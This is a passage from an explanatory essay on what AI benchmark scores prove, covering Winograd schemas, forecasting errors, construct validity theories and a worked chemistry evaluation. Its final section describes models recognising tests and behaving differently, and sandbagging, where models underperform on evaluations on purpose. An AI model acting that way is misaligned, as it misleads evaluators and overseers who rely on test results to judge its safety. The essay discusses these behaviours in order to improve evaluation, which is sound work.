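Elazar and colleagues then tested models that had not trained on the puzzles by having them fill in "large" or "small" after the noun. The best one solved 57.6% of the original pairs but only 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, where guessing would get 25%. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on the puzzles. Filling in a word is somewhat different from identifying a pronoun, but a version trained to fill in words did slightly better, so the change of task probably doesn't explain the low scores.

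Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They now say that the puzzles were easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. They think their mistake was to assume that a machine would have to solve the puzzles the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence. Another researcher had predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance.

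Later models still have the problem to some extent. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded WinoGrande puzzles so that the missing word came at the end, and models did worse, although few of the puzzles seemed to have been memorised. Still, the 2019 scores look more significant now than they did in 2022, because the approach behind them, training large models to predict text, later produced models that write olympiad proofs. The scores were poor evidence that the 2019 systems had common sense, but anyone who took them as a reason to expect much more from language models was right.

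### Forecasts that were too low

In the same year that Kocijan and colleagues published their post-mortem, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. The 169 participants were either experts in the relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Four were about AI test results. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

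| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An outcome with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise does not prove that a forecaster was careless. But both groups gave all four results a probability below 50%, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability each time. Their general skill at forecasting didn't make up for knowing less about AI, at least on these questions.

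The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more in 2024 than they did (the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million). They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a formula, so this doesn't show that the formula would have predicted the AI results correctly.

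These forecasts of AI's test scores were too low, which is a separate error from misjudging what a high score would mean. The same person could easily have underestimated how soon AI would match people on a test and overestimated what would follow.

### Different mistakes need different remedies

The Winograd designers mistook their test for a quick probe of understanding, when there was an easier way to pass it. They had looked hard for shortcuts, but could exclude only the ones they thought of. One researcher suggested in 2013 that programs should also have to explain their answers. The designers left this out because they saw no clear way to mark explanations, and so gave up a possible check on shortcuts.

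Hinton's main mistake was to confuse a task with a job. Forecasters can avoid it by finding out what people in the job do all day. Gans and his co-authors tried this for medical imaging in *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep, at least for some time, including choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the machine. Other specialists might take over those roles, so the book did not predict that radiologists' jobs would be safe.

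A forecaster can also be right about a capability and wrong about its adoption. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few programs that American regulators allow to work without a doctor. According to Mousa, it may examine only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, and must reject poor photographs and refer the patient to a specialist. Its maker also agrees to compensate clinics that follow the rules for harm from its errors. None of this would show up in an accuracy score. Hinton partly made this mistake too, but many of the models were also not yet good enough to replace anyone.

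Dismissing a narrow result can mislead forecasters just as badly. In early 2025, models could answer contest problems correctly but could rarely write proofs. Anyone who concluded that the correct answers meant nothing was out of date by July. The tournament's participants could not have made this mistake in 2022, because those results did not exist yet.

Doubting every test score would have improved forecasts about the Winograd schemas, such as the trophy and suitcase sentence, but worsened forecasts about the olympiad. A forecaster has to ask why a prediction based on a particular score is likely to fail, considering whether the test has a shortcut, how much of the job it covers, who has to approve the system, and how fast the system is improving.

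### How much a few famous cases can prove

Writers keep returning to Hinton's advice because it was so confident and failed so visibly. Forecasts that quietly came true get less attention. Suppose AI had matched people on 100 tests, and the wider ability had followed within five years in 80 of those cases. A sceptic could still cite 20 failures, and an enthusiast could cite 80 successes. Cases picked this way can refute a claim that parity always leads to the wider ability, or never does, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

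Gans nevertheless thinks that radiology is very informative. People have called radiologists the canary in the coal mine for AI and jobs. Their work was digital, partly repetitive and full of clear benchmarks, so if AI did not displace them, other workers should worry less. The argument is weaker for workers who are not protected, as radiologists are, by insurers requiring a licensed physician's approval. Content moderators have no such protection, and Mousa notes that machines make 94% of decisions to delete posts on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Radiology is also evidence only about the AI that existed at the time.

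The tournament offers better evidence than the anecdotes because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. But four AI questions are a small sample, and they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of getting all four results, and the experts' about 1 in 500. A single mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused every miss, so together the misses may be little stronger evidence than one miss alone. The next group of questions, due to be settled in 2030, covers economic effects such as labour-force participation as well as AI progress.

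## What evidence would justify the wider claim?

Psychologists faced this question long before language models existed, and AI researchers now borrow three theories of construct validity from psychology and educational testing. The theories differ on what makes a test valid, and therefore on what evidence an evaluator needs.

### Three theories of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that a trait gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of lawful relations to other traits and to things people can observe. Someone who says that a test measures mathematical reasoning should therefore first say what mathematical reasoning is related to. Scores on the test should then correlate with scores on other maths tests (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on unrelated tests (discriminant validity).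 Kearns points out that if models' maths scores correlate as closely with their geography scores as with each other, the tests may only be measuring how good models are at benchmarks.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores. Correlation between the two is not enough. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes mercury expand. To show that a chemistry test meets it, an evaluator would have to find something in the model that amounts to knowledge of chemistry and show that changing it changes the answers.

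Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, holds that validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test score, not to the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this account to machine learning. An evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions needed to reach it from the score, and collects evidence for and against each one. If some assumptions turn out to be weak, the evaluator narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the steps from score to conclusion to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion can't be reached if any one of them fails.

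Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of inferring that progress on ImageNet is progress on recognising images in general. One weakness in this inference is the scoring rule, which allows five labels per photograph and counts the answer as correct if any of them is right. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct, but a list with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

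### Which theory suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account to the causal account and Kane's. The causal account is hard to apply because nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as if it did. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben objects that Kane's account gives evaluators little help in saying what reasoning is.

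To test the network itself, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human abilities. People who hear that a model can "reason" will assume the word means what it means for a person, so the test should measure reasoning in that sense.

Some evidence suggests that this map doesn't fit models well. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from the theory and tried to fit the results of 591 language models. They got an acceptable fit only after merging reading and writing with subject knowledge into one ability and adding a general ability behind every task. Kearns concludes that importing whole theories of human cognition is a mistake. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may turn out to be different, so the finding doesn't refute the proposal.

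A bigger problem is what to do when results contradict the network. For example, some studies have found models with strong reasoning and weak working memory, although the two correlate in people. An evaluator could blame the benchmark or revise the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but admits that there is no straightforward way to choose. Someone who makes this choice after seeing the results could defend almost any claim. Publishing the expected correlations in advance would make that harder.

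In practice the theories overlap considerably. The paper that adapts Kane's account, which Freiesleben co-wrote, also requires a theory of the ability whenever the claim is about something like reasoning. An evaluator can also look for causes without examining the model's internals, by changing a relevant fact in a question and checking whether the answer changes. However, borrowing from psychology doesn't guarantee good tests. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

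### Using benchmarks only to rank models

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks should not be treated as measures of general ability, because any benchmark is finite and specific. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to display everything in the world.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that the reliable result of a benchmark is its ranking of models. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. The main ImageNet-era designs also ranked in the same order when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset made to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

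Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a score. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs the score only as a compass, to show which version is better. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs it as a certificate, so its absolute level has to be meaningful. Regulators already rely on benchmarks for such decisions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks an important role in identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

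A ranking of models that stays the same from one test to another doesn't support a claim of human parity, because people's position in that ranking may change. For example, the best model of 2020 beat some of the five trained people in Shankar and colleagues' study on the original ImageNet pictures, but none of them on the newer ones.

Rankings of language models are also less reliable than rankings of image classifiers were. Developers train language models on different material, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more text resembling the test. Hardt suggests training all the models on the same test-specific material before comparing them.

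Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding a model can change the order of the others. Suppose model A beats model B on one task and B beats A on another, so their average ranks are equal. If someone adds a weak model that comes last on the first task but between B and A on the second, B's average rank becomes better than A's.

### What benchmark developers check

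In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read the papers that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review shows how much evidence developers usually provide.

| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
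| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% of papers that the review found to offer evidence of validity include some whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only about a third compared their benchmark with a similar one, which Cronbach and Meehl's account calls for.

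These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse.

A benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim but doubtful for a wider one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, a generally valid test of school maths, but they are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning. Even a claim about arithmetic can be too wide. Contests that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on their questions wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

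### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns's 2025 thesis tries to put numbers on construct validity, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The usual method, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's 19 scores and f is the list of its hidden abilities. The weights in L show how much each task depends on each ability, and e is the error for each task. Larger models generally score higher, so Kearns adds the assumption that abilities depend on size:

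f = w log n + u.

Here, n is the number of parameters in the model, w is how quickly each ability grows with size, and u is everything that size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and levels off at 100%.

In ordinary factor analysis, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, which includes size and the S-shaped curve, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant ability was mostly a proxy for size. But when Kearns used the curve without size, the figures were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have removed the dominant ability, so the evidence that this ability was mostly a proxy for size is weaker than the thesis suggests.

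Including size improved the statistical model on measures that balance fit against complexity, but made it slightly worse on measures of fit alone. A more useful test is whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how that task depended on those abilities, and predicted the highest 20%.

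Kearns's method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone, and it beat size alone on all 19 tasks. The best existing method, observational scaling laws, had an error of 1.47. Kearns's method beat it on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from a single task. The estimated abilities clearly contain information that size does not, but Kearns hasn't shown that the new method is better than the existing one.

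All 19 tasks are multiple choice, and Kearns acknowledges that many are contrived. Predicting scores on one task from scores on the other 18 is good evidence that the scores reflect something shared, but it doesn't show that the shared abilities would help anyone do a job.

### From short answers to expert chemistry

Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 short chemistry questions correctly, while working chemists average 160, and its developer announces that the model has expert knowledge of chemistry. The developer should first define "expert knowledge of chemistry". One reasonable definition is knowing what a working chemist knows and being able to use it on written problems. Bean and colleagues advise stating what a definition leaves out, so the developer could add that this one excludes laboratory skill.

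The claim then needs evidence at five steps. Their general order is based on Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework, and the tests below are one way to provide that evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence for it | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model would do as well on more questions like these | New questions, for the model and the chemists | Only the model's score falls |
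| The score depends on knowing chemistry | A negative control, and questions with a key fact changed | The control scores nearly as high |
| The knowledge isn't tied to short answers | A second format, such as finding mistakes in worked solutions | The model rarely finds the mistakes |
| The model can use the knowledge as chemists do | Tasks from chemists' work that the test left out | Chemists reject most of the model's work |
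| The model can handle cases nobody has seen | Predictions of later experiments | The model does no better than the control |

The model's score of 170 out of 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. That range applies only to questions of the same kind, and only if the model hadn't seen the test questions in training. The developer should therefore write new questions after training ends. The chemists need to answer them too, because the new questions may be harder, and the developer should report who the chemists are and how they took the test.

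Colby's team built RANDOM-PARRY, a negative control that ignored the interviewer. A control that knows no chemistry is harder to build, because nearly every language model knows some. A developer could instead train a small model on school-level text and plenty of practice with short-answer tests. If it scored 75%, the other model's 85% would be weak evidence of expertise, but if it scored 20%, test technique would be a poor explanation for the 85%. The developer could also change one fact in a question so that the right answer changes. Litmus paper turns red in an acid and blue in a base, so a model that still answers "red" when the question is changed from an acid to a base probably isn't using the chemistry.

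The developer can test chemistry in a second format by asking the model to find the mistake in a solution that reaches the wrong answer. A model that gets answers right by working through the chemistry should usually be able to do this. If the developer tests many models, it can also check whether scores on the two chemistry formats correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history test, as Cronbach and Meehl's account predicts.

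Chemists might give the model tasks outside the test, such as interpreting a set of measurements, criticising a research plan or explaining why a white paint turns yellow. Other chemists would then grade complete answers from the model and from people without knowing which were which. The developer should choose these tasks before seeing how the model does on them, so that it can't keep only the ones that went well.

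The model, the control and the chemists could each predict which of two catalysts will give more product in 100 experiments that a laboratory hasn't run yet, so none of them could have memorised the results. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the chemists got 70, the control 52 and the model 71, that would be strong evidence for the developer's claim. It wouldn't establish that short-answer scores indicate how well a model can make such predictions. For that, the developer would have to test many models and see whether those with higher short-answer scores also made better predictions.

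Even good evidence at each step leaves a fair amount of doubt about the whole claim. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With evidence for only the first two steps, the developer can still say that the model answers short chemistry questions as well as these chemists and that test technique doesn't explain its score. Those findings are useful, but they don't establish "expert knowledge". A claim that the model helps people do chemistry would also need a trial with users.

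### Why a low score proves less

A model may fail a test of something it can do because the prompt is unclear, a tool is missing or the answer format is awkward. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require particular output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries.

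Poor elicitation weakens the evidence from a fail much more than the evidence from a pass. Suppose 90% of systems with an ability pass a test, compared with 5% of systems without it. If the probability that a system has the ability starts at 50%, a fail lowers it to about 10%. Now suppose bad prompts cut the pass rate among capable systems to 40% and leave the other rate at 5%. A fail then lowers the probability from 50% to only about 39%, but a pass still raises it from 50% to about 89%.

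Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a single attempt misses. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to do them well on any one attempt. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60. This method works only on tasks that are hard to pass by luck, since 60 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer to a four-option question. Even on a suitable task, one success in 60 shows only that the model can sometimes do it, which is far short of doing it reliably.

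Even when many attempts fail, the reason may be the methods people tried. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 contest in which researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. The best score was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, and left out some things that mattered, so the low scores don't establish that young people's lives are unpredictable. One child did better at school than predicted because of strong social support outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. A claim that a language model can't do something needs similar care, and should state which prompts and tools the evaluators tried and how many attempts they made.

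### When a model recognises the test

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

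How much this matters depends on the claim. A learner who checks the mirrors constantly during a driving test has shown that they can drive that way, but not that they will when driving alone. Similarly, recognising a chemistry exam doesn't teach a model chemistry, so a high score is still evidence of knowledge. It is weaker evidence of how carefully the model will work for an ordinary user, or of whether it will admit that it doesn't know something.

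A larger test doesn't solve this problem. The usual statistical argument for adding questions assumes that the test is a fair sample of the situations the evaluator cares about. If the model behaves differently in tests, a 10,000-question test will measure its behaviour in tests more precisely but may be as wrong about ordinary use as a smaller test.

Recognising a test could also make a model's score too low. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. A model that sandbagged only when it recognised a test could fail there and succeed elsewhere, so better prompts might not reveal the ability.

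Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by giving it the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like an ordinary request. If the results differ, the test score is a poor guide to ordinary use. Matching results are reassuring only if the model didn't recognise the second version as a test too. Records of real use avoid this difficulty, but evaluators can usually collect them only after people have started using the model.
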